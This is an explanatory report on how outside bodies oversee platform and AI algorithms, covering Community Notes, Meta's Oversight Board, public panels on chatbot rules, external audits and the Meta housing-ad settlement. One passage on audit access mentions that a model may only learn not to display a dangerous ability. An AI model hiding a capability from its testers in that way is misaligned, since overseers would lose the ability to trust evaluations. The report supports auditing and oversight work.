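About 9.4% of volunteers' notes on X had the status "helpful" and 87.1% still needed more ratings, according to data updated to June 2026 (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025, *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X*). The helpful share has broadly declined since May 2024. A low share is partly intentional, because the system is supposed to reject weak and partisan notes, but good notes fail too, which is more worrying. The Oversight Board cites a study of misleading posts for which volunteers had proposed accurate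 notes. In 74% of cases, X never showed users those notes.

The shortage of ratings seems to be getting worse. From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, submitted notes rose by 59% but ratings per note fell by 35%, according to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026). These figures imply that total ratings rose by only about 3%. One likely reason is that X now lets AI systems write notes. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI contributors wrote just over half of all the notes visible on X, according to the news site Indicator. The extra notes don't help much if people don't have time to rate them.

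Authorship is also concentrated, with the top 1% of authors writing 36% of the helpful notes since 2024. Many volunteers leave, and it is uncertain whether the low publication rate contributes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) reports an earlier finding by Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues that publication made first-time authors 5% more likely to stay. They had compared authors whose notes scored just above and just below the 0.4 threshold, who should be similar in other respects. With newer data, they describe any positive effect as unclear.

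Published notes often arrive late. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found that, for notes about health, the median delay was 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours until raters reached a verdict. The Oversight Board cites two studies that found average delays of 26 and 65.7 hours. A few very slow notes can raise an average, and the studies covered different posts, so these numbers don't necessarily conflict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found that notes written later took longer to be rated helpful and received that rating less often.

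The delay matters because notes reduce sharing once they appear. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* describes research in which reposts fell by nearly 50% and replies and quotes by more than 30%. Suppose a post would get 1,000 reposts without a note, and 800 of them come before the note is visible. Halving the remaining 200 prevents 100 reposts, or 10% of the total. Notes that appeared within an hour could prevent many more reposts, even with the same effect on each reader.

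Notes don't seem to make the people they correct post less. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 posts that received a visible note with 28,886 similar posts whose notes stayed hidden. Over the next four weeks, the two groups of users did not detectably differ in how much they posted.

Community Notes changes what people see, and researchers have measured its effect, which they have not done for most recommendations from Meta's Oversight Board. Its weakness is coverage. During the 2024 riots in Southport, England, five prominent accounts that spread false information published 1,060 posts, and only one of those posts received a note.

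### Meta's version and the Oversight Board

In January 2025, Meta announced that it was ending professional fact-checking in the United States and introducing its own community notes, which it built on X's published algorithm. Contributors must be over 18, have an account more than six months old without serious violations, and have a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta then admits people from a waiting list at random. Unlike a fact-checker's "false" rating, a note does not reduce a post's distribution.

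By September 2026, Meta's program had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced more than 50,000 notes. In July alone, more than 200 million people in the United States saw one. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares the 50,000 notes with the more than 49 million pieces of content that carried fact-checking labels in the European Union in 2025. He coordinates a network of European fact-checkers, so he has an interest in the comparison, and the EU is a bigger market. But he also points out that once a fact-checker has rated a claim, Meta's software can label copies automatically, whereas each copy needs its own community note. Most of the gap probably comes from the matching software rather than from how hard the two groups worked.

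In November 2025, Meta asked the Oversight Board how to decide which countries to leave out when it expanded community notes, but not whether the notes worked or should replace fact-checking. Meta gave the Board some general figures in confidence but not detailed data of the kind X publishes, so the Board relied mainly on research about X. The Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion.

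The Board advised Meta to stay out of countries in crisis or protracted conflict and those with persistent obstacles to internet access. It also advised Meta to initially leave out countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and to leave out repressive countries until it could show that it protected contributors' identities. In other countries, the Board recommended caution or delay in some cases, for example before risky elections or where Meta couldn't support the local languages.

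The Board's most interesting objection is that X's equation models disagreement along a single line. If a country has two large groups that disagree about most things but share a prejudice against a small minority, a hostile note about the minority could win support from both groups, and the software would treat this as agreement across a divide. Experts told the Board that engineers could design the algorithm to handle several divisions at once. That would help only if enough members of the minority took part for the software to detect their disagreement.

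The Board therefore made one formal recommendation. It asked Meta to send its criteria for choosing countries every six months during the initial expansion, with evidence of how it had applied them. On 5 June 2026 Meta agreed "in part". Meta's *Community Notes PAO* says the company intends to update the Board and will discuss the format and substance of the reports, but it gives no date for the first one.

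Three months later, Meta announced tests in 16 Latin American countries. The Oversight Board (2026) responded that some of them certainly had the risk factors it had described, and that it was still waiting for the first report. The Board had recommended using Freedom House's rankings, which rate Nicaragua and Venezuela, both among the 16, as not free. Meta won't show notes to the public during the tests, which removes most of the danger from misleading notes. But Meta will still have a record of contributors' opinions, and the Board had wanted proof that Meta could protect such records.

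Meta followed the advice to test before launching, but it had already told the Board it planned to do so. So far, there is no clear evidence that the opinion changed the choice of countries or the algorithm.

### Panels that write rules

A public panel usually considers general principles instead of particular posts. Its views can influence a model only if the company turns them into rules and then trains or instructs the model to follow the rules.

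Meta has held several Community Forums with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. One in 2022 brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. A 2023 forum on AI chatbots had 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and another in 2024 had nearly 900 from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. Participants read background material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after.

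Because of the repeated survey, the forums provide good evidence of how discussion changes people's opinions. In 2023, for example, majorities in all four countries supported chatbots that used past conversations to personalize their answers, as long as users knew about it. There is much less evidence that the forums changed Meta's products. Meta decided what to do with the results, and it doesn't appear to have published which views on chatbots it adopted or rejected, or a comparison of a model before and after the forums. Many companies were adding memory to chatbots anyway, so even a product that matched the participants' wishes wouldn't show that the forum had influenced it.

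### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic went further in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI, which it published in October 2023 with the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to judge and improve its answers. For the experiment, about 1,000 American adults proposed principles and voted on one another's proposals through Polis, an online tool that groups people by how they vote. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

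The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, and kept those with enough support across the groups that Polis found. They rejected statements that divided the groups, such as one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty first. They then merged and reworded the remaining statements for use in training. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with the one Anthropic had written. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities.

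Anthropic then trained one model on the public constitution and a comparable model on Anthropic's own constitution. The constitution was the main difference between the two models, and most claims about outside influence lack such a comparison. The models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people who chatted with them found them similarly helpful and harmless. On a test of social stereotypes, the publicly guided model showed less bias in all nine categories.

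Both were research models, and the publicly guided one did not replace Claude. The experiment's one documented effect on a released product came in March 2024, when Anthropic introduced Claude 3 and said it had added a principle about respect for disability rights from this research. Anthropic chose that principle and did not publish a test of its separate effect on Claude 3, so the improvement was shown only in the research model.

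### OpenAI's survey

In August 2025 OpenAI compared the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and gave reasons (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025).

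OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, which the participants never read. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time, and differed most over political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected how it read the document. The survey compared people's opinions with a model's reading of the rules, so the 80% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT's real answers matched what people wanted.

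A researcher and an automated system each proposed changes to reduce the disagreements, and OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally. One adopted change clarified that the model may write persuasive political content for a broad audience on any topic, including a particular politician or party. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not adopt two other requests. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, which OpenAI considered too risky because it could enable large-scale targeting of individuals. Many also supported erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI postponed until it had done more research and product work.

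OpenAI's later reversal on adult mode shows how little a panel can settle by itself. Many survey participants had supported erotica, while the company's expert council opposed it. But the participants had judged examples in isolation, and OpenAI noted that they hadn't weighed erotica against children's safety or emotional dependence, the council's main concerns.

OpenAI changed the text of its rules, but it did not report retraining a model because of the survey or measuring different behavior afterwards. It also never asked the participants whether the final wording reflected their views. OpenAI says in *our approach to the model spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public input. A follow-up would be more informative if OpenAI gave models the old and new wording and asked the original participants to rank the answers without knowing which wording produced each one.

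### Who controls the jury

Whoever chooses a panel's questions has a lot of influence over its answers. Valve asked jurors whether a player had cheated, but gave them no way to discuss whether a permanent ban was fair. OpenAI selected the prompts, and said when it published the results that it was less likely to accept changes to its highest-level rules. Anthropic's participants could propose their own principles, which gave them more control, though the researchers still decided which statements were relevant.

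Community Notes contributors choose which posts to write about. On X, they tend to pick posts by political opponents, so the notes don't cover a representative sample of misleading content. Meta also uses software to order the posts and notes that contributors see. If a post with a note request probably breaks Meta's rules, the software makes it less prominent while it waits for human review. The Board pointed out that these may be the posts that most need a note.

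Eligibility rules can trade representativeness for expertise. Valve's experienced players could recognize a suspicious shot, but they weren't typical of all players. That matters little for judging cheating but more for writing a chatbot's rules, and OpenAI's requirement that participants read English excluded most of the world. Open enrolment, however, lets organized groups join. According to research the Board cites, 5–20% of raters acting strategically could suppress helpful notes on X. On Meta's platforms, a note can still lose its helpful status for two weeks after it appears, which gives such a group time to vote it down.

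The company also decides what effect the volunteers' verdicts have, and can change that later. Valve removed its jurors' direct power over suspects, X let AI write notes, and Meta chose not to reduce the reach of posts with notes.

Unusually, X lets outsiders check how it uses contributors' ratings. It publishes both the ratings and the code, so Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues could recalculate the scores. Meta told the Board that it planned to publish comparable data, but the Board was still asking for it in September 2026. Without the data, a contributor whose note never appears on Facebook can't tell whether the raters disagreed, too few people rated it, or Meta had set a higher threshold.

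## What overseers are allowed to see

An oversight body needs information to judge a system and, later, to check whether the company kept its promises. For the later check, Shiffman and colleagues, who tracked Meta's compliance for its Oversight Board, distinguished two kinds of evidence. Implementation data, such as internal documents or a screenshot of a new notice, shows whether the company made a change. Impact data, such as error rates or the share of users who break the rules again, shows whether the change worked.

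A single recommendation can call for evidence both that a change was made and that it worked. In an early case, the Board asked Meta to always tell users which rule they had broken. A screenshot could prove that Meta had added this to its notices. But the Board hoped clearer notices would encourage people to follow the rules, so it also asked how often users reoffended before and after the change. By December 2023, Meta had reported the recommendation as done without giving the Board any evidence.

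Impact data is usually harder to get, because Meta may never have counted what the Board wants to know.

### Unanswered questions about Trump's posts

Facebook suspended Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and later asked the Oversight Board to review the decision. The Board sent the company 46 questions. Facebook declined to answer seven of them and answered two only in part. Some of the questions it declined concerned how its news feed and other features had affected the visibility of Trump's posts, and whether the company had studied their role in the events of 6 January. Facebook gave much the same grounds for refusing as the bylaws now list, along with attorney-client privilege.

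The Board could judge Trump's two posts from that day without the answers because the posts were public. It agreed that Facebook was right to suspend him but rejected the indefinite length of the suspension. It also had to consider whether a milder measure might have been enough, and wrote that Facebook's refusal to answer made this difficult to assess. Facebook might have reduced the danger by changing its ranking system months earlier if that system had spread Trump's claims of a stolen election well beyond his followers, but the change would have helped much less if nearly all his readers were followers who sought him out.

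In February 2021, the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, urged the Board to postpone its ruling until Facebook commissioned an independent study of its design decisions, according to the institute's *Knight Institute Responds to Oversight Board's Decision*. The Board ruled in May without such a study. A delay would have put some pressure on Facebook, but it would also have prolonged a suspension the Board considered improper.

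### What Facebook left out about cross-check

The Board also first learned of cross-check through the Trump case. The system gave prominent users' posts extra reviews before Facebook removed them. Facebook did not mention it when referring the case, and described it only after the Board asked whether Trump's accounts had gone through ordinary moderation. The Board recommended that Facebook explain cross-check and compare its error rate with that of ordinary moderation. In its reply, Facebook did not give meaningful criteria for including an account, and said that cross-check applied to only a "small number of decisions".

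In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal published internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee. In one, a confidential 2019 review, Facebook's own staff called the favoritism "not publicly defensible". The coverage also described how a football star posted intimate images of another person without consent, and how the post stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views.

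The Oversight Board concluded in October that Facebook had "not been fully forthcoming". Facebook admitted that it should not have used the phrase "small number of decisions", which was true only in comparison with the millions of decisions it made each day. ITPro's *Facebook's Oversight Board demands more transparency* quotes the Board's report on a more serious omission. Facebook had not explained that some posts by listed users stayed up without ever receiving the extra review, even though a first check had found that they broke the rules.

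The Oversight Board had asked Facebook a sensible question about Trump's accounts and received an answer, but it could not tell how much the answer left out. The Board's own statistics would not have revealed the omission. In the cases it had decided by the end of June 2021, Facebook had fully answered 130 of its 156 questions (83%). That rate gives a routine question about a post the same weight as one about a hidden system, and it counts an incomplete answer as complete until someone discovers the gap.

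After the leak, Facebook asked the Board for a formal opinion on cross-check and agreed to share the documents that the Journal had already reported on. The company, which changed its name to Meta that October, answered 58 of the Board's 74 new questions fully, 11 partly and five not at all. According to Platformer's *The real scandal inside Facebook's cross-check program*, Meta took almost five months to respond to a question about which accounts were on its lists, and then provided only limited aggregate data, citing privacy. The Board replied that Meta could have addressed those concerns and still disclosed more.

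Even so, the Oversight Board learned a great deal that outsiders had not known, and published it in December 2022:

- Posts by listed users stayed up during the extra reviews, which took more than five days on average. The average was about 12 days in the United States and 17 in Afghanistan and Syria, and one post waited 222 days.
- Reviewers eventually cleared between 30% and 90% of these posts, depending on the period.
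- Since 2021, an algorithm had also selected posts by other users for a second review if, for example, they were likely to be mistakes or to reach many people. Reviewers cleared about 80% of those they examined in early 2022 and about 70% that spring.
- Meta employed too few reviewers for this second group. If nobody looked at a post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original penalty.

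Together, the last two findings suggest that Meta left many known mistakes uncorrected. If 1,000 posts went unreviewed and 70% were innocent, Meta would have wrongly penalized 700. The true share was probably lower, because reviewers were supposed to start with the posts the algorithm ranked highest. The Board still thought it highly likely that Meta was penalizing a significant number of innocent posts.

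The Board could not establish whether cross-check made Meta's decisions more accurate overall. Meta offered the share of posts that reviewers cleared as a core measure of success, but that share only measures how often later reviewers disagreed with earlier ones. The later reviewers could also be wrong, and some of them could apply exceptions that ordinary moderators could not. To compare cross-check with ordinary moderation, Meta would have had to check a sample of decisions from each against expert judgement, and it did not show the Board that it had done so.

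### Meta's response in 2023

The Oversight Board made 32 recommendations about cross-check. On 3 March 2023, Meta's president of global affairs announced that the company would carry out 11 fully and 15 partly, assess the feasibility of one and refuse five (Clegg, *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, 2021, as updated that day). Meta promised to brief the Board twice a year and to publish how many accounts had automatic exemptions from particular rules.

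The Board recommended that Meta clear the backlog of posts awaiting review, but not by making the algorithm select fewer of them. This condition was meant to prevent Meta from reporting a shorter queue while leaving more mistakes uncorrected. Meta accepted the recommendation in full. To verify the result, the Board would need to know how many posts the algorithm selected each quarter and how many were waiting.

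Most of the refusals kept information from the public. Meta declined to mark protected accounts, to tell users when the author of a post they had reported was on a list, or to let users apply for protection. It argued that marking accounts would attract attackers, and that revealing who had protection could lead to more harmful posts. It also kept its detailed criteria secret to prevent people from manipulating their way onto the lists.

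The security argument is reasonable for a dissident whom Meta protects from false reports. But the Board had asked Meta to label politicians, media organizations, business partners and other public figures with commercial value to the company, and would have let everyone else choose whether to be labeled. A label would hardly help attackers find a head of state. Because Meta refused, a user who reports a politician's post still can't tell whether special treatment explains a delay.

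### The Wampum Belt case

In August 2021, an Indigenous artist in North America posted a picture of a wampum belt, a traditional artwork made from woven shells. The belt commemorated children who had suffered in Canada's residential schools, and its title, "Kill the Indian / Save the Man", quoted the slogan behind such schools. One classifier scored the post as possible hate speech, with low confidence, and another predicted that it would reach many people, so Meta's system sent it to a human reviewer, who removed it. A second reviewer rejected the artist's appeal. Meta restored the post after the Board chose the case.

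The Oversight Board wanted to know whether this was a rare accident. According to its *Wampum belt* decision, Meta regularly measured the accuracy of its hate speech enforcement, but not separately for counter speech, meaning posts that quote hatred to condemn it. When the Board asked for data on the classifier and its thresholds, Meta said it did not have enough time to prepare them. Both human reviewers worked in the Asia-Pacific region, and Meta could not say whether reviewers made more mistakes with posts from other parts of the world.

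The Board therefore recommended a study of how accurately Meta treated art and posts about human rights abuses, including how the reviewer's location affected accuracy. Thirteen months later, Meta reported the precision of its hate speech enforcement as a whole, which it called "consistently very high".

That overall precision figure could not show whether Meta was wrongly removing one group's posts. Suppose Meta removes 100,000 posts as hate speech and is right about 95,000 of them, a precision of 95%. Suppose the 5,000 mistakes include all 200 posts by Indigenous artists about past abuses. Leaving those 200 posts up would raise Meta's precision only to about 95.2%.

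Meta had a practical reason for not doing the study. Its reviewers recorded only whether a post broke the rules, not whether an exception applied, so specialists would have had to find and label examples by hand. A rough estimate might not have required many examples. If Meta had wrongly removed 20 posts in a random sample of 200, the estimated error rate would be 10%, give or take about four percentage points. Finding 200 suitable posts would have been the harder part. Shiffman and colleagues concluded that Meta declined because the study would have taken resources from work it considered more important.

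In Platformer's *Meta's data dance with its Oversight Board*, Shiffman said that some parts of Meta were always slow with everybody, but that the staff who dealt with the Board were "fighting for us hard" inside the company. Years later, the Board was still asking for better accuracy figures. In *New decision sets out nuanced approach to allow content criticizing state actions*, it called on Meta to publish its internal audits of hate speech enforcement in a form that people could compare across languages or regions.

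### What a classifier's test set would reveal

Shiffman and colleagues also describe a request that would have let the Board measure a classifier's performance itself. Developers check a model's performance on a collection of examples called a test set. For each classifier it was interested in, the Board asked for the threshold, along with the correct label and the classifier's output for every item in the test set.

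Suppose a test set contains ten posts, with these outputs from the classifier:

- **Posts that break the rules:** 0.97, 0.94, 0.91, 0.82 and 0.66.
- **Innocent posts:** 0.88, 0.75, 0.52, 0.31 and 0.12.

An overseer could then calculate what would happen at any threshold.

| Threshold (invented data) | Rule-breaking posts removed | Innocent posts removed | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
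| 0.9 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 71% | 100% |

The Board needs all three items. Without the correct labels, nobody can tell which removals were mistakes. If Meta provided its final decisions instead of the scores, the Board could check the current threshold but not an alternative. Without the threshold, the Board wouldn't know which row of the table described the live system.

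The Board could also check whether the classifier wrongly removes some kinds of posts more often than others. Suppose the innocent posts that scored 0.88 and 0.75 are the only counter speech in the set. At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier removes one of those two posts and none of the other three innocent ones. A real test set would need far more examples to support a conclusion, but the calculation would be the same.

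A test set can mislead an overseer who doesn't know how the company put it together. Half of these ten posts break the rules, while on a real platform the share might be 1%. Out of 10,000 posts on such a platform, the classifier with a threshold of 0.8 would remove 80 of the 100 that break the rules, but also 1,980 (20%) of the 9,900 that don't. Precision would fall from 80% to about 4% with the same classifier and threshold. The labels may also be wrong, since they record the decision Meta thinks its rules require. In a case like the wampum belt, the Board might want to relabel some of the posts itself.

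The Board also requested the results of experiments behind Meta's product decisions, such as how much weight to give different types of content in the feed. These results could have helped with the questions about Trump that Facebook refused to answer. Shiffman and colleagues do not report that Meta supplied either the test sets or the experimental results.

### Public data

Outsiders can avoid some of these refusals by collecting public data, as the Board did to check whether posts with an Iranian protest slogan had reappeared. But its usual tool, CrowdTangle, was of limited use for most cases because they concerned posts on ordinary users' accounts, and copies of those posts seldom appeared in the database unless they had gone viral. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024. The Meta Content Library includes more public posts, but a collection of visible posts can't show how many Meta removed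 or what score its classifier gave them.

Meta's regular enforcement reports do include removals, but only as totals for broad areas such as hate speech, whereas the Board's recommendations usually concern a small part of one rule.

### Testing face analysis from outside

With output-only access, testers see only what a system returns. This worked well in 2017, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men, for whom the error rates were below 1%.

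Buolamwini and Gebru informed the companies and published their results in early 2018. That August, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. *Actionable Auditing* (2019) reports the results.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
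| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

This is a measured change in deployed algorithms, which the Oversight Board has rarely been able to show. All three companies named in the first study did better than Amazon and Kairos, which suggests that the publicity contributed. The comparison is not conclusive, because nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, and they might have improved just as quickly from a worse start. The three companies also knew which kind of pictures the researchers used, so they may have improved less on other photographs.

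The independent test was valuable even where a company had published its own figures. IBM had reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on similar pictures, roughly a fifth of what Raji and Buolamwini found. Amazon disputed the result for its software, saying that the researchers had used an outdated version and that guessing gender was a different task from matching faces. The second point was correct, but Amazon could have published comparable error rates for face matching.

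Raji and Buolamwini could do all this without the companies' cooperation because anyone could submit photographs to the software and the researchers had their own labels. A tester cannot study Meta's hate speech classifier this way because Meta doesn't offer it as a public service, and posting thousands of insults to see which ones Meta removes would break the platform's rules.

### New York's task force

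New York City created a task force in 2018 to recommend how to govern the automated systems its agencies used to make decisions. Council member James Vacca had proposed that agencies publish their source code. The law that passed set up the task force instead, and did not require agencies to disclose proprietary information or anything that might interfere with police work.

New York City's task force on automated decision systems included academics, lawyers and city officials. In April 2019, almost a year after the mayor appointed them, two of the academics, Solon Barocas and Julia Stoyanovich, told the City Council that the city had not identified a single automated system to the task force. They had asked for examples so they could test their ideas on real cases.

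The task force's final report, in November 2019, proposed general principles and a central office to coordinate the agencies' work. The mayor immediately created a post for an algorithms officer. But the task force did not assess any particular system, so it could not have told an agency to change one. Its members had more relevant expertise than most of the Oversight Board, but this made little difference without access. Even a list of each system's purpose, supplier and known error rates would have let them decide where to look first, without revealing any code.

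### Oracle's inspections at TikTok

Oracle, an American software company, has had much deeper access to TikTok. US officials feared that the Chinese government could use TikTok's owner, ByteDance, to collect Americans' data or manipulate their feeds. To try to avoid a ban, TikTok moved American users' traffic to Oracle's servers in 2022 and offered to let Oracle inspect its source code. In August 2022, Axios reported that Oracle had begun to review TikTok's ranking algorithms and moderation models.

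In 2024 the US Justice Department told a federal appeals court that TikTok's code ran to about two billion lines and that Oracle had estimated it would need three years to review them. Engineers would presumably have changed much of the code by then. Source code also doesn't contain everything that determines a feed. Reviewers can learn from it which quantity the system maximizes and which user data it takes as input, but much of the system's behavior depends on what the model learned from data.

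In January 2026, a new joint venture took over responsibility for TikTok's American data and recommendation algorithm. Oracle owns 15% of the venture and, as its security partner, is responsible for auditing compliance with the national security terms. The venture said it would retrain the algorithm on American users' data and keep it in Oracle's cloud.

Oracle can see far more than the Oversight Board can, but it partly owns TikTok, the company it inspects, and sells it services. Neither Oracle nor TikTok appears to have published the findings, so the public cannot tell whether Oracle found any manipulation or whether TikTok changed anything as a result. There are good reasons to keep an unrepaired security flaw secret, but they don't apply to the number of reviews completed, the kinds of faults found, or how many TikTok repaired.

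### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues, argues that testers should have access to more than a system's outputs. Internal access can include the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its code and training data, and the company's logs or documents.

One argument for giving overseers access to a model's weights is that it helps them find rare failures. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs and may never find the one that causes harm. With the weights, they can calculate which small changes to an input would make a failure more likely, which is much more efficient than guessing. They can also train a copy of the model a little further to find out whether it has lost a dangerous ability or has only learned not to display it.

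Internal access also helps overseers explain a failure. From outputs alone, they may learn that a system makes a mistake but not whether the training data, the model or a separate filter caused it. In the case of the Colombian police cartoon, outsiders could have noticed the removals, but only internal records could show the wrong entry that caused them. Documents can also show which risks a company tested for and which it ignored.

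Companies object that every additional person with access to a model could leak or steal it, and that competitors could learn from its code or training methods. Casper and colleagues reply that a company could let auditors run advanced tests remotely without downloading the weights, or bring them to a secure site, and could hold them legally responsible for leaks. Other industries already give auditors confidential information on such terms. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, and a leak of a powerful general-purpose model would do much more damage than a leak of a nudity classifier.

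Privacy needs a different solution, because logs and training data may contain messages from people who never agreed to an audit. The company can remove names, or let an auditor analyse the data on its own servers and take away only the totals. Totals protect privacy less well in a small community, whose members may still be easy to identify. An auditor who sees only totals also has to trust that the company included all the relevant data. The Oversight Board had good reason not to assume this of Facebook, which had not been fully forthcoming with it about the cross-check program.

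Some audits can be done without a model's weights. For most of the questions that Meta left unanswered, the Board would have learned more from logs, thresholds and a well-labelled sample of posts than from the weights. The weights would have let it run a classifier on posts of its own choosing, but they would not have shown how long a politician's post waited for review or how many people saw it.

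Deeper access also tends to come with stricter confidentiality, as with the secret removal count in the Colombian cartoon case and the non-disclosure agreements at Axon. An overseer can use secret information to give better advice, but the public then has to trust the overseer's judgement, as it must with Oracle. Outside testers of frontier AI models work under similar restrictions. One compromise is to agree before the audit which results the overseer may publish, so that the company can't make that decision after seeing them.

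The Board can negotiate for such terms but cannot impose them. Regulators can subpoena the data, as Platformer pointed out when Shiffman and colleagues offered regulators the Board's methods as a model.

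## Courts, settlements and regulators

A court, unlike Meta's Oversight Board, can order a company to change a deployed algorithm and punish it for refusing. The best evidence of this power's effect comes from a US government lawsuit over housing advertisements on Facebook. The lawsuit led to numerical targets for a live system, and outsiders have since tested that system.

### The housing advertisement lawsuit

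An ad on Facebook reaches its audience in two stages. The advertiser chooses who may see it, for example adults near Chicago. Facebook's delivery system then picks who among them sees it, largely by predicting who will respond. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica showed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude users by race in the first stage. Facebook restricted those options in a 2019 settlement with fair housing groups. But the same year, researchers found that the second stage could also skew an ad's audience by race and sex, even when the advertiser had excluded nobody.

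In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the Fair Housing Act, its first case under that law to challenge algorithmic bias. The department objected to Meta's targeting options, to a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing audience, and to the ad delivery system. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled immediately. It agreed to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads, to build a fairer delivery system by the end of the year, and to pay $115,054, the maximum penalty under the Act.

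The penalty was trivial for a company of Meta's size, but the department had leverage because it could return to court if it found the new system inadequate.

### How to measure a skewed audience

Meta called its new software the Variance Reduction System. It compares the people who see a housing ad with the ad's eligible audience, meaning users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Suppose an apartment ad has been shown 1,000 times:

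| Group (invented figures) | Share of eligible audience | Share of the ad's first 1,000 views | Share of views after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 12% | 16% |
| Hispanic | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| White | 50% | 62% | 56% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs, between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the views. For the first 1,000 views, the differences are 8, 4, 12 and 0 percentage points, so the variance is 12%. This means that 120 of the 1,000 views would have to move from white users to Black and Hispanic users to match the eligible audience. Halving the sum avoids counting each of those views twice. After the adjustment, the variance is 6%.

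The formula weights each eligible user by how many ads that person saw in the past month. If 100 men saw 200 ads each and 100 women saw 100 ads each, men would count as two-thirds of the eligible audience, and an ad shown to men twice as often as to women would have a variance of zero.

### How the system corrects it

*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), written entirely by Meta staff, describes how the system works.

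1. While a housing ad runs, Meta counts its views by sex and estimated race. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and zip codes. To protect privacy, it adds random noise to the totals.
2. Whenever a user is about to see an ad, Meta holds an automatic auction among the ads that could fill the space. Each ad's score depends on the advertiser's bid and the ad's quality.
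3. Two trained models, one for sex and one for race, receive a numerical summary of the user's activity and an indication of which groups have seen too little of the housing ad. Each votes on whether to raise the bid, and the system raises it only if both agree.
4. The system multiplies the bid by a fixed amount, chosen because it would have lifted a housing ad to the top in about 40% of past auctions. If the models don't agree to raise the bid, the system can lower it enough to put the ad last about 85% of the time.
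5. The new views change the totals, and the process repeats.

The two models never receive the user's sex or race, so they have to rely on patterns of activity that go with them.

Meta tested the system for two weeks on a randomly chosen group of ads. The share of ads with a variance above 10% was 76% lower for sex and 54% lower for race than among ads without the system. A version that could only raise bids reduced the shares by 54% and 30%. Both versions achieved smaller reductions than in Meta's simulations, where the full version had reduced the shares by 92% and 68%.

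This is much better evidence of a changed algorithm than almost anything in the Oversight Board's record. Random assignment makes it likely that the software caused the improvement, and Meta built the software because the settlement required it. But the figures come from Meta, so it matters who checked them.

### The targets and the reviewer

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on targets that rose in three steps over the year. For ads with at least 300 views, for instance, the share with a racial variance of 10% or less had to reach 69.7% by April, 74.0% by August and 80.1% by December. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results every four months. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for May to August 2024:

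| Ads within the limit | Target, 300 views or more | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta's margin was smaller at first. According to Guidehouse, 81.3% of ads met the 10% limit for race in the last four months of 2023, 1.2 points above the target. The targets were evidently demanding enough that Meta could have missed one.

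Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated every result from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, and its answers matched Meta's exactly. That proves little, since the same formula applied to the same totals should give the same answer. Guidehouse's other checks were more useful. It ran Meta's calculation on artificial data to look for errors, and it recalculated the real results as if every ad with doubtful data had exceeded the limits. That recalculation lowered the share of ads within the 10% limit for race only from 83.8% to 83.0%.

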